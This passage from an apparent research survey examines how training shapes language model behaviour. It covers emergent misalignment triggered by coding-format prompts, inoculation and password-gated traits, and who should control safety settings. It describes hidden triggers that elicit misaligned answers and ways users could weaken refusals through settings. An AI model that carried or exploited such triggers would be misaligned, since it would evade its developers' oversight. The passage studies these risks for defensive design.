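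Training data can also create such a condition without an added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt resembled the coding data. The code format had in effect become a tag for misaligned behaviour. With conditional training, the developer at least knows which tag to test and block.

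Some changes to training reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, restoring the training instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In a different model, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement learning setting. Anthropic measured this without the training instruction, so the figure doesn't show how much of the behaviour other prompts could still elicit.

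*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes leaving the instruction off some clean examples, so the model also learns how to behave under other prompts. This makes the method more like conditional training, in which the model sees examples of both tags. In one version, the instruction makes the bad trait depend on a password, and clean examples appear with incorrect passwords. The developer could keep the correct password secret, as with a hidden tag.

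Inoculation can also make deliberate misuse easier. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. They suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### Who should set which control?

With several reward signals, a developer can let users set some and keep others fixed. User choice is easiest to justify where people want different things and the results mostly affect only them, as with length, reading level or formality. Choice can also help people avoid a developer's mistakes. If a harmlessness reward is higher for evasive answers, as in the yogurt example, users who can't adjust it have to put up with needless refusals. Some people also have good reasons to request bad text, such as a moderator who needs examples of insults to test a filter.

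The case for fixed limits is strongest where a setting can hurt someone else. For example, a user who turns off protection for personal information gives up other people's privacy. Fixed limits also protect against settings that a user chooses by accident or without understanding them. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) make the related argument that higher-priority control signals should override an AI agent's ordinary task.

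Preference weights are a poor way to enforce a limit on harmful answers, because a user can put nearly all the weight elsewhere. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another scores 4 for both. With weights of 90% on helpfulness and 10% on harmlessness, the harmful answer wins by 4.6 to 4.0. If the developer instead requires a harmlessness score of at least 4 and uses the weights only to choose among the remaining answers, the safer one is chosen whatever the weights. Users could still choose how blunt, funny or detailed the answer should be.

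Access can also depend on who the user is. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. For models that run on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement in which everyone uses the same filtered model, but only trusted users can have it consult a database of the missing knowledge. This relies on filtered models still being able to use information in the prompt. Either arrangement requires someone to decide whom to trust, and a legitimate researcher without the right credentials may lose access.

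Such limits are much weaker once people can download and modify the model. They can set every tag themselves, and even a separate control channel offers little protection against someone who can change the model's internal activity. Knowledge the model lacks is harder to restore, but its absence also affects people with good reasons to want it.

Even if the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the safety tag fixed, other controls can affect safety. A request for more humour or less caution, for example, might weaken refusals. The developer would therefore need to measure safety across the settings available to users, especially in rare combinations.
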